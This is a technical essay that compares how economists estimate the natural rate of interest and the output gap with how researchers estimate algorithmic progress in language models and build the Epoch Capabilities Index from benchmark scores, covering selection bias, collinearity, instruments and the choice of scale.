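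Averaging over several quarters helps only while r* stays constant. Averaging over twelve quarters would reduce the standard error from 3.5 points to 1, but in this version of the model r* typically drifts by 1.3 points in that time. The ratio of drift variance to noise variance is about 0.01, which by the formula above gives a gain of about 0.1. This rough calculation agrees with Laubach and Williams's estimate that the filter eliminates nearly 10% of the existing error each quarter.

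The link between the gap and inflation is also weak, with an estimated slope of 0.04 that is not statistically significant at the 5% level. When Laubach and Williams added hours worked as another indicator of the business cycle, the average standard error of potential output fell from 3.25 points to 0.59. They warned that this precision might be spurious, because the added equation assumed a fixed trend in hours. Adding hours also moved the lowest estimated natural rate from 1992 to 1974, and the highest from 1965 to 1983.

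An index of algorithmic efficiency, A, would raise the same difficulty. Suppose A drifts and capability, itself estimated from test scores, equals k log₁₀(A × T) plus noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. If k is known to be 10, one model's capability determines A to within a factor of 10^(2/10), or about 1.6. If k is 5, the factor is about 2.5.

American real interest rates rose and fell many times between 1961 and 2000, so Laubach and Williams could estimate the slope in their output equation with some confidence, even though the slope is small. The effect of training compute on AI progress is harder to estimate because compute at the frontier has mostly risen, which makes it collinear with time. A Kalman filter would not remove that collinearity.

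### Estimates made in real time

Smoothed estimates can make a method look more accurate than it was when people had to rely on it. Laubach and Williams treated their smoothed estimates as the truth and calculated that the errors in the filtered estimates had a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, larger than the 0.8-point standard deviation of the smoothed natural rate itself.

Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, tested estimates of the output gap more strictly. For each quarter, they took the output figures available at the time, before later corrections, and separated trend from cycle using eight methods. They then compared the results for 1966 to 1997 with estimates from the data published in 2000.

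In Orphanides and van Norden's 2001 working paper, the typical revision was larger than the standard deviation of the final gap for six of the eight methods. The real-time and final estimates had opposite signs between 22% and 49% of the time, depending on the method. The errors were also persistent, so an estimate that was too low in one quarter was usually too low in the next. In the trough of the 1975 recession, the method that fitted a straight line to output showed a severe shortfall in real time, but its final estimate was roughly zero.

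To find the causes, Orphanides and van Norden changed one element at a time. They first replaced the original figures with the corrected ones, still using data only up to the quarter in question. Next they estimated the model's parameters on the full record. Finally they used the later observations to estimate the gap itself, which turns a filtered estimate into a smoothed one. The table shows the typical size (root mean square) of each change, in percentage points of output, for two state-space models. The components do not add up to the total because they partly offset or reinforce one another.

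| Source of revision | Harvey–Clark model | Kuttner model |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections to published data | 0.66 | 1.14 |
| Re-estimated parameters | 0.37 | 2.82 |
| Later observations | 1.44 | 0.60 |
| Total | 1.82 | 3.97 |

The Harvey–Clark model lets trend growth drift, and most of the revision to its estimates comes from later observations. The Kuttner model assumes constant trend growth and adds an equation for inflation. American growth slowed during these decades, so each new estimate of the constant rate was lower than the last, and the estimates of past output gaps changed as well. Because the Kuttner model holds trend growth fixed, its filtered and smoothed estimates agreed closely, but this agreement depended on parameter values that nobody had in real time.

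Adding inflation did not make the state-space models more reliable, because estimating the extra parameters introduced more error. The revisions were sometimes larger than the models' stated uncertainty implied. For the Kuttner model, the typical revision was three times as large as the standard error implied. The true errors may well be larger than the revisions, because the final estimates are also uncertain.

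A filtered estimate can be useful even when it is unreliable. Laubach and Williams simulated a central bank that sets its interest rate by a formula containing r*, and scored its performance by the variability of output, inflation and interest rates. The score was 34% worse with the filtered estimate than with exact knowledge of r*, and 53% worse with an assumed constant of 3%. Laubach and Williams assumed in these simulations that their model describes the economy correctly, which probably favours the filter.

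### The pandemic revision

The Kalman filter requires the size of the noise to be predictable. In the second quarter of 2020, output fell so far that the model's residuals for the United States and Canada were 9 to 10 times the usual outlier threshold of two standard deviations. Output rebounded in the next quarter, although the model assumes that successive shocks are unrelated. The New York Fed suspended publication of the estimates and resumed it in May 2023 with a revised model.

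*Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest after COVID-19* (Holston, Laubach and Williams, 2023) describes two changes. The first allows the noise in output and inflation to be larger in 2020, 2021 and 2022, by factors estimated from the data. This reduces the gain. In the simple model with q at 0.01, making the standard deviation of the noise ten times larger for one observation reduces the effect of a 10-point surprise from about 1 point to 0.01. The second change temporarily lowers potential output in proportion to an index of how strict each country's pandemic restrictions were.

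With data up to the second quarter of 2023, Holston and colleagues estimated natural rates in the United States, Canada and the euro area that were within a few tenths of a percentage point of those for 2019, with almost the same standard errors. They acknowledge that this contradicts commentators who expected heavy public borrowing to raise the natural rate. In their model, slower trend growth offset any increase in z. The level of potential output changed more, and at the end of 2022 it was about 4% below its pre-pandemic projection in the United States.

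They obtained similar natural rates when they changed the dates of the noisy period or used other measures of the real interest rate. But replacing their estimate of US potential output with the Congressional Budget Office's made the estimated natural rate substantially negative both during the pandemic and in the decade before it. They stopped estimating the model for the United Kingdom because newer data had weakened the estimated link between interest rates and output so much that the natural rate estimates became "highly unreliable".

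### A dispute over the drift in z

The most direct criticism concerns the ratio that controls the drift in z. Buncic (2020), in *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate*, argues that the downward trend in z drives the estimates from the 2017 version of the model. In a paper whose first version dates from October 2020, Buncic adds that the procedure for estimating the ratio differs from Stock and Watson's method and cannot recover the quantity it is meant to measure. The Riksbank's edition of *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams estimates of the natural rate* reports that the procedure finds substantial drift even in a simulation where z does not drift. After corrections, the estimated ratio is much smaller and statistically insignificant, and the natural rate falls less.

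In the original American estimates, trend growth fell by about 0.7 points between 1965 and the early 1990s. Because c is close to 1, this explains less than a quarter of the 3.2-point fall in r*, and nearly all the rest comes from z. Laubach and Williams's test rejected a constant z at the 1% level, but if that test shares the fault that Buncic describes, the rejection is weak evidence that z moved.

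Holston and colleagues cite Buncic's work and retain the median-unbiased step. They say they have aligned the assumptions across the stages of estimation, and call these adjustments minor. This responds at least partly to the criticism that the stages were inconsistent, but a simulation is needed to test whether the revised procedure still detects drift in z when there is none. The dispute casts less doubt on their finding that the natural rate stayed low after the pandemic than on the long decline before it, because the rate could stay low without z falling after 2019.

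## Language-model loss: innovation modelled as a time trend

Laubach and Williams let the natural rate drift and tried to estimate how much it drifted. The first statistical studies of algorithmic efficiency, A, made the stronger assumption that A grows at a constant rate and is the same for every developer on a given date, so they could use the date as a proxy for innovation.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, introduced this method using about a hundred image classifiers. They assumed that the logarithm of effective compute rises linearly with both the calendar year and the logarithm of training compute, T. In their fit, a year adds 0.159 and one unit of log compute adds 0.154. A year of innovation therefore has about the same effect as one more unit of log compute, or nearly a tripling of T. They estimated that A doubles every nine months, with a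 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. They had too few models to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warned readers not to conclude that progress had been constant.

One of the two later agreed with a reader that researchers everywhere had raised their compute at a similar rate, so compute is nearly collinear with the date. The method works only because models published in the same year still differ somewhat in compute, so the reasons they differ matter a great deal.

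### From loss to a doubling time

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measuring performance by loss. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/20 has a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so this model has a perplexity of 20. Lower values of loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

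They started from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β.

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponents α and β determine how fast the other two terms shrink as N and D grow. Doubling the data cuts the last term by 23% if β is 0.37, but by less than 3% if β is 0.04. Training compute, T, is roughly 6ND.

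Innovation enters as two multipliers that grow exponentially with the date Y, measured from a reference date Y₀:

effective N = N × e^(g_N (Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(g_D (Y − Y₀))

Substituting effective D into the scaling law turns the data term into

(b/D^β) × e^(−β_year (Y − Y₀)), where β_year = β × g_D.

The regression estimates β and β_year, and their ratio is the growth rate of data efficiency, g_D. The same calculation with α gives g_N. Since T is proportional to N × D, A grows at the rate g_N + g_D and doubles every ln 2/(g_N + g_D) years.

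In the first version of the paper, β_year is 0.036 and β is 0.040, so their ratio, g_D, is 0.90. The corresponding ratio for parameters is 0.004/0.068, or 0.06. The two ratios add up to 0.96, the yearly growth of A in logarithms. A therefore grows by a factor of 2.6 a year and doubles every 8.7 months. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on random resamples of their data, the median doubling time was 8.4 months. Compute requirements halve in the time A takes to double.

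The split between the two multipliers is unreliable. Neither year coefficient differs significantly from zero, and resamples that raise one tend to lower the other. Their sum is more stable and positive in 95% of resamples. In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to parameters from data, but changed the overall result much less.

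### The data, the formula and the estimate

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models from papers published between 2012 and 2023, and about 231 had the information they needed. These models had scores on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank, which are standard collections of text. To stop a few papers from dominating the results, they kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more.

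They then compared about 90 variants of the formula by cross-validation, fitting each to all the models except one and checking how well it predicted the one left out. Their preferred variant has separate values of a and b for each collection of text but common exponents and rates of progress. It sets E to zero because they could hardly estimate it from the data. This variant explains about 91% of the variation on held-out models.

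Some variants let innovation change the exponents instead of multiplying N and D. These explain between 88% and 91% of the variation, so the data give little basis for deciding whether innovation saves the same factor of compute at every scale or a factor that depends on scale. The assumption of a constant rate of progress is also hard to test. When Ho and colleagues let the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020, they found faster progress after every break, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017.

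The paper has two main versions. The table gives the time for compute requirements to halve, and the last column gives the equivalent yearly growth of A.

| Version and formulas used | Median halving time (months) | Interval (months) | Yearly growth of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, preferred formula | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 (95%) | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| First version, ten best formulas | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 (95%) | 2.9× (1.6× to 256×) |
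| Published version, preferred formula | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) | 3.9× (2.1× to 12×) |
| Published version, all formulas compared | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 (90%) | 3.0× (1.4× to 133×) |

The first version's abstract reported a halving time of about 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. Ho and colleagues kept the 8 months in the published abstract but widened the interval to 2 to 22 months. Ho's essay gives the result as 3× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 64×. The 64× comes from a halving time of exactly 2 months, which means six halvings a year. The unrounded 1.7 months would give about 130×, so the upper limit is extremely sensitive to rounding. In the published paper, Ho and colleagues doubt the fast end of the range.

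Ho attributes the wider interval to updated data, and Ho and colleagues report that they reviewed the dataset again and corrected errors. Judging by the table, the interval also widened because the first headline figure came from a single formula, while the second pooled all of them. The preferred formula's interval changed much less, and even in the first version the ten best formulas together allowed halving times as short as 1.5 months. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of formula. Ho also mentions in the essay that Parker Whitfill found a bug in the study's code, which did not change the numbers very much.

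Small differences in the estimated rate lead to large differences in A over time. Between 2014 and 2023, the central estimate implies that A rose about 22,000-fold. A halving time of 22 months would make it 30-fold, and 2 months would make it about 10¹⁶. Ho and colleagues note that they never directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They compare the 22,000-fold rise with a roughly million-fold increase in training compute, and so attribute slightly under two thirds of the growth in effective compute to training compute. In economics, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) already use the central estimate of 3× a year as an input when adjusting American AI training output for quality in *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper that does not represent the Bank's official position.

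Like Solow's residual, the time trend absorbs whatever else lowers the loss without changing N or D. For example, a model usually predicts better when it can read more of the preceding text. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% of the reduction from all measured algorithmic progress. Changes in how researchers divide text into tokens or prepare it for testing can also lower perplexity. Ho and colleagues argue that such changes in testing are too small to explain the trend, because a year of estimated progress lowers perplexity by about 10%.

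### Developers that know their own quality

In an August 2025 note, Whitfill objects to the assumption that A is the same for every developer on a given date. Taken literally, it implies that Anthropic, xAI and a university laboratory all had equally good algorithms in 2025. Differences between developers would matter little if they were random, because the trend would still describe the average. But developers learn how good their algorithms are from small experiments before they choose their data and compute, which creates the selection bias that Marschak and Andrews described for firms.

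Whitfill works out the consequences in a simplified case, in which E is zero and N is so large that its term disappears. Taking logarithms leaves

ln L = ln b − β ln D − βg(Y − Y₀) − βq.

Here g is the true growth rate of data efficiency, and q is the developer's hidden quality, the amount by which the logarithm of its data efficiency exceeds the average for that date. The analyst fits the same equation without q. Let m be the yearly growth of ln D, V the variance of ln D around its trend, and s the covariance between ln D and q. The bias then follows in three steps:

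1. Among models of the same date, one with an extra unit of ln D has, on average, s/V extra units of q. Its log loss is lower by β(1 + s/V), and the analyst attributes the whole difference to data. The estimated exponent is therefore β(1 + s/V).
2. Hidden quality has no trend, because q measures only deviations from the average. The analyst therefore gets the total yearly fall in log loss right. It is β(g + m).
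3. Dividing this fall by the estimated exponent, and subtracting the growth of data, gives the estimated rate of progress:

estimated g = (g + m)/(1 + s/V) − m.

The error is −(g + m) × s/(V + s). Whitfill proves that this error has the opposite sign to s when s is greater than −V. A positive covariance therefore makes progress look slower than it is, and a negative one makes it look faster.

Suppose that g is 0.45, data grows at 1.2 a year in logarithms, and V is 1.

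| Covariance of data with hidden quality (s) | Estimated exponent ÷ true exponent | Estimated g | Implied doubling time of data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 18 months |
| +0.25 | 1.25 | 1.65/1.25 − 1.2 = 0.12 | 69 months |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.65/0.75 − 1.2 = 1.00 | 8 months |

Collinearity makes the bias worse, because V is small when all developers follow nearly the same trend. If V were 0.5 and s were still plus or minus 0.25, the two estimates would be −0.10 and 2.10. An analyst who got the first estimate would conclude that algorithms had been getting worse.

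Whitfill also simulated the bias using the actual dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' study. He set β to 0.37 and the true rate to 45% a year, about half of what they had found, and gave each model a random hidden quality. The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation between quality and data was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions against taking these magnitudes too seriously, since they depend on how much he let hidden quality vary.

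Whitfill leaves the sign of the correlation open. It could be positive, because the skills that let a company assemble a huge dataset also tend to produce good algorithms, or negative, because a company with better algorithms needs less data. In his hypothetical example, Anthropic can beat xAI's best model with a modest dataset, so if it cares only about having the leading model, it has no reason to gather more.

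The test collections could produce a negative correlation. A model trained on a small set of Wikipedia articles has little data, but its data closely resembles the WikiText test, and that match counts as hidden quality here. The effect can be large. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size lowered WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. To check whether such differences affected their estimate, they refitted the formula using only the models trained on the benchmark's training text and not on its test text, about 85% of the sample. The halving time was 5.7 months, close to the 6.1 months for the full sample. This mismatch is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though the models in that group may still differ in other hidden ways.

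### A ninefold gap between exponents

One piece of evidence suggests that the correlation is negative. Hoffmann and colleagues, and a later replication by Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated β at about 0.37 from experiments that held the algorithm fixed, so hidden quality could not have biased the result. The first version of the study by Ho and colleagues estimated β at 0.04. Replacing 0.04 with 0.37 divides the estimated rate of progress, β_year/β, by about nine, so Whitfill concludes, as a first pass, that the study overstates progress by around that factor. He adds that the two estimates of β could differ for many reasons besides selection.

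Whitfill's own formulas show that selection can't easily account for the whole gap. By step 1, an estimated exponent of 0.04 and a true one of 0.37 would require s/V to be −0.89. On average, a developer with ten times as much data as its contemporaries would then have to use it about eight times less efficiently. The selection bias would also have distorted β_year, which the ninefold correction leaves at 0.036. Correcting both coefficients, with data growing at 1.2 a year as in the example, gives a true g of

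(0.90 + 1.2) × 0.04/0.37 − 1.2 = −0.97.

This would mean that data efficiency fell by more than half every year. The corrected rate is positive only if data grew by less than about 0.11 a year, which is hard to believe because models were trained on a single benchmark at the start of the period and on much larger collections of text by the end. Either selection explains only part of the gap, or the simplified equation is too crude for this comparison.

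Ho and colleagues had noticed the gap before Whitfill wrote, and they attributed their low exponent to the range of their data, which barely constrains it. They compared their fitted curve with Hoffmann's law and with an earlier one by Kaplan and colleagues, whose exponent for compute is much closer to theirs. The curves diverge strongly below about 10¹⁸ or 10¹⁹ FLOP and again above 10²² FLOP, but have similar slopes in between. About 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and the curves are hard to tell apart over much of that range.

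Leaving out the irreducible loss, E, could also lower the estimated exponent. Suppose a model's loss of 3 consists of 2 that is irreducible, 0.5 due to limited parameters and 0.5 due to limited data. With β at 0.37, 1% more data lowers the loss by 0.37% of 0.5, or about 0.0019. A formula that sets E to zero has to divide the whole loss between parameters and data. If it assigns 1.5 to each, an exponent of only 0.12, a third of the true value, produces the same improvement. The year coefficient shrinks by the same factor, so β_year/β is unchanged and the estimated rate of progress is still correct.

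Ho and colleagues considered this explanation and gave it little weight, because a formula that included the irreducible loss, E, produced very similar exponents. However, the fitted value of E on WikiText-103 was almost exactly zero, which made the formula nearly identical to the one without E. The check therefore shows that their data cannot determine E, but not whether omitting E distorts the exponents.

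The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to the error in g. Selection would bias g, while omitting the irreducible loss might barely affect it. If the exponent is hard to estimate, g is less certain but could be too high or too low.

Ho accepted much of the criticism in his essay. He called the assumption of equal quality across laboratories "clearly false" and described Whitfill's argument as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that algorithmic efficiency increases several-fold each year, mainly because several different methods give fast rates. His best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. This estimate covers all of training, including the later stages that the 2024 study left out. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they share a bias, and Whitfill argues that the same problem affects almost every estimate based on models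 that developers chose to build.

### Random assignment and instruments

Whitfill suggests two remedies. The first is to run experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. If researchers train one design with randomly chosen amounts of data, hidden quality cannot be correlated with D, and the comparison gives an unbiased estimate of β for that design. To measure innovation, they have to train old and new designs under the same conditions, as later retraining studies do. Such experiments are much smaller than frontier training runs, so applying their results to the frontier requires another assumption about scale.

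Combining β from experiments with the time trend from published models works only if both sources use the same formula and β does not change as algorithms improve. The experimental exponent describes how one design's loss responds to data after allowing for irreducible loss. Using it in a formula without an irreducible-loss term can make progress look like decline, as in the calculation that produced −0.97.

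The second remedy is an instrument, which is something that changes how much data or compute a developer uses but has no connection with the quality of its algorithms and affects loss in no other way. In the simplified case,

β = −(difference in ln L due to the instrument) ÷ (difference in ln D due to the instrument).

Suppose an accident forces some developers to train on half as much data as they had planned. Their loss should be about 3% higher than that of similar developers who had no accident if β is 0.04, and about 29% higher if β is 0.37. It doesn't matter which developers had better algorithms, as long as the accident was unrelated to the quality of their algorithms.

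Whitfill does not name a specific instrument. A delay in delivering chips or connecting a data centre to the grid could serve as one. If the developer had settled its training method before the delay, the resulting smaller run shows the effect of compute. A long delay would be less useful, because engineers might spend the time improving the algorithm. Suppliers may also serve their most successful customers first, in which case the delays would not be independent of quality.

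American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, which began in 2022, affected many more developers and limited their compute for reasons unrelated to any one company's algorithms. But Chinese and American developers may differ in hidden quality, so an analyst would have to compare how each group changed after the restrictions took effect. Scarce chips also gave Chinese companies a reason to work harder on efficiency. If they succeeded, the restrictions changed both T and A, and an analyst would underestimate the benefit of compute. Models trained soon after the restrictions would be the most informative, but stockpiled chips would have reduced the effect on their compute.

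Public computing grants may offer a cleaner comparison. When a programme ranks applications and funds those above a cut-off, the teams just above and just below it should be similar in quality. A lottery among eligible teams would be better still. The analyst would need results from both funded and unfunded teams. These grants mostly support runs far below the frontier, so they would provide little evidence on whether innovations save more compute in larger runs.

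Falling chip prices would not work by themselves, because they reach every developer at about the same time and are therefore collinear with the date. An instrument for data is even harder to find. A court ruling that forced some companies to delete copyrighted books would reduce D, but it would also change the quality of the remaining text, which counts as part of A. The full formula has separate exponents for parameters and data, so it requires at least two instruments that shift N and D in different proportions. An analyst with only one could estimate the effect of total compute by assuming that developers keep a fixed ratio between N and D, but developers changed that ratio in response to Hoffmann's law.

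## The Epoch Capabilities Index: capability inferred from benchmark scores

The 2024 study of language-model loss could compare models directly because they all predicted text from a few standard collections. Researchers now test frontier models on many different benchmarks, whose scores are not on a common scale. Epoch AI lists a version of GPT-5 mini that scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. Each percentage depends on the difficulty of the test as well as the model's capability, C. Researchers have to put such scores on one scale before they can credit an improvement to innovation, and that scale, like innovation, can't be observed directly.

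The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. It was developed from the model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which adapts a method that educational testers use to compare students who took different exams.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

A raw exam mark depends on both the student's ability and the exam's difficulty. Item response theory separates them by placing students and questions on the same scale and assuming that the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

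p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − d))).

Here p is the chance of a right answer, C the student's ability, d the question's difficulty and a its discrimination, or slope. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. Rearranging gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a(C − d).

The left-hand side is the log-odds. Each additional unit of ability adds the slope, *a*, to the log-odds, but it raises the score by fewer percentage points near the top and bottom of the curve. With a slope of 1, successive units raise a score from 50% to 73%, then to 88%, then to 95%.

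Many benchmarks do not publish results for individual questions, so Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as a single question and use the model's average score as p. They chose the logistic curve as a smooth version of the idea that scores rise roughly in line with capability, except when a benchmark is too easy or too hard for the model.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and the same improvement takes about 13 points.

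A steep benchmark therefore gives more precise information, but only near its own difficulty. In the current version of the index, scores vary around the curve with a standard deviation of 2s√(p(1 − p)), where s is the benchmark's noise at a score of 50%. Dividing by the steepness of the curve at that point, a × p(1 − p), gives the error in capability implied by one score:

2s ÷ (a√(p(1 − p))).

If s is 0.10, a score of 50% determines capability to within about 1.9 points on ARC-AGI and 5 points on WeirdML. A score of 99% on ARC-AGI determines it only to within 9.6 points. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

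### How shared benchmarks link models

Suppose two models, P and Q, take an easy benchmark and a hard one. The table gives their scores, with the log-odds in brackets.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| P | 73% (1) | 27% (−1) |
| Q | 88% (2) | 73% (1) |

Q leads by 1 unit of log-odds on the easy benchmark and by 2 on the hard one. The capability gap is the same on both, so the hard benchmark must have twice the slope. If the easy benchmark has slope 1 and difficulty 0, P's capability is 1 and Q's is 2. The hard benchmark then has slope 2 and difficulty 1.5, which gives Q a log-odds of 2 × (2 − 1.5) = 1, as observed.

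Two more models, R and S, each took only one benchmark. R scored 88% on the hard one, and S scored 50% on the easy one. R's capability is 2.5 and S's is 0. These values can be compared because P and Q took both tests, and the formula predicts that R would score 92% on the easy benchmark. If no model had taken both tests, the difficulty of the hard benchmark could have any value, and nobody could tell whether R was better than S.

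The first four scores determine four unknowns exactly, so they cannot test the formula. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from which to estimate about 250 quantities. The scores covered about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. They dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks and chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. They did not use release dates or training compute, so their method did not assume the steady rise in capability over time that they found.

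The links are weakest at the top of the scale. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of these benchmarks.

### Two fixed models

Setting the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 was a normalisation, like the one Ho and colleagues apply to WinoGrande. Fixing the capability values of two models sets the scale's zero point and unit equally well.

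Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. If P and Q were those two models, the conversion would be

new scale = 110 + 20 × old scale.

R would then have a capability of 160 and S would have a capability of 110. The hard benchmark would have a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, and Q's log-odds would still be 0.1 × (150 − 140) = 1. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its high-effort setting, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points.

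Because Epoch AI fixes the scores of these two models, those scores have no margin of error, and the intervals for all other models describe their position relative to the fixed pair. The intervals tend to widen with distance from the pair. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scores 149.6, 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which scores 162.5, and nearly 18 points wide for LLaMA-7B, an early model that scores 96.0. Errors in estimating the fixed models still distort the other scores. If the fit overestimates the true gap between the two by 10%, every other gap looks about 9% smaller than it should.

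Epoch AI refits all the scores together as new data arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody tests it again. GPT-4 scores 126 in the September data but 122 on Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's figures.

### Equal steps and the choice of curve

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the model, both rises add the same amount to the log-odds on any given benchmark. This follows from using a logistic curve, and a different scale paired with a different curve can give the same predictions.

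To see this, replace each capability C with e^C and each difficulty d with e^d. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), become

(new capability ÷ new difficulty)^a.

Every predicted score stays the same, but capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Progress that is steady on the first scale accelerates on the second. Collecting more scores could not settle which scale is right, since both predict the same scores. The logistic curve determines the spacing of the scale, and fixing the values of two models then sets its zero point and unit. The essay *General capability* compares this to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

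Any such change preserves the ranking of models and the dates at which they pass a given level, because a higher score stays higher. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and the first model with openly available weights to pass it in the September data was a Qwen3 model from July 2025, at 144.8. That lag is seven months on any increasing scale. The true lag might be five months, since DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025 scored 142.0, with an interval that includes 142.7. In principle, estimates of the compute needed for a fixed capability don't depend on the choice of scale either.

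Claims about acceleration do not hold up. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one break to the capability of frontier models and found that the rate of progress rose by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 of their units a year, or from roughly 8 to 16 ECI points. On its latest trend page, Epoch AI fits separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to other models. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Claude Fable 5 has the highest score in those data, 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8). Globaia now puts the frontier at 174, but it also gives GPT-4 a different score, so the difference between 174 and 162.5 would not be a reliable measure of recent progress.

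All these rates assume the logistic scale. Capability can also be measured by time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. If that relation held, a constant 14 points a year would multiply the horizon by about seven every year, so the number of minutes gained each year would keep growing. Conversely, a scale that compressed all capabilities above the April 2024 frontier by a factor of 1.95 would remove the break that Ho and colleagues found, and it would fit the scores equally well if the logistic curves were bent to match.

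Epoch AI also looked for acceleration in other measures, including METR's time horizon, and found a similar break in some of them. This makes it less likely that the break comes from one set of tests. But Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon because that makes past progress roughly linear, so this comparison also depends on the choice of scale.

Even on an agreed scale, a detected acceleration can be noise. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress with no acceleration, their method still detected one 38% of the time on average. If one period in five contained an acceleration and the method detected every one, only about 40% of its detections would be correct.

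### One ability or several

The index assumes that a single capability determines a model's results on every benchmark, apart from noise. A factor model relaxes this by giving each model several abilities. With two, the log-odds become

a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ − constant,

where a coding benchmark might have a large a₁ and a benchmark of image understanding a large a₂.

A single capability value for each model predicts most scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues' formula explains an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. However, some of the errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

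In a 2025 analysis that Ho and colleagues cite, Greg Burnham found this pattern by applying principal component analysis to nearly the same data. The technique finds the weighted sum of scores on which models differ most, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. These two components accounted for most of the variation. The first was close to the general index, and the second combined strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics. Burnham called the second component "Claudiness" because Claude models often have this profile.

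A dominant first component is weaker evidence for a single ability than it seems. Developers improved coding, mathematics and vision together between 2023 and 2026, so newer models are better at all three. Scores would therefore be strongly correlated across models from this period even if the abilities were unrelated. This is the same problem as the collinearity between compute and calendar time. A stricter test would compare models released at about the same time, because shared progress cannot produce the correlation among them.

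The distinction matters when developers improve one ability alone. Suppose a new model gains 10 points in coding and none in vision. An index that gives coding three quarters of the weight rises by 7.5 points, while one that gives it a quarter rises by 2.5. If compute was unchanged, an analyst using the first index would credit innovation with three times as much progress as one using the second. The weights depend partly on which tests exist. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence, and they think their collection of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

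Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as the general index. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. The separate indices would allow estimates of innovation to use a different rate of progress for each field, but each index uses fewer benchmarks than the general index, and Epoch AI requires only two benchmark results to calculate a score.

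### Scores that rise without ability

Developers can train a model on material that resembles a benchmark, or on the benchmark's questions if these have leaked into the training data. The benchmark is then easier for that model than for others of equal capability. In the formula, the benchmark's difficulty falls from d to d − h for that model alone. Researchers in educational testing call this differential item functioning.

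A model with a capability of 140 should score 50% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. If training for the test adds 5 points to its apparent capability, it scores 73%, the same as a model with a capability of 145 that was not trained for the test. If this happens on only one of ten benchmarks, that score stands out from the other nine, but if it happens on all ten, the scores look the same as those of a model whose capability is 5 points higher. If the whole industry gained 2 points a year in this way, only 12 of the index's 14 points a year would be real progress, and an estimate of algorithmic efficiency, A, would include the other 2.

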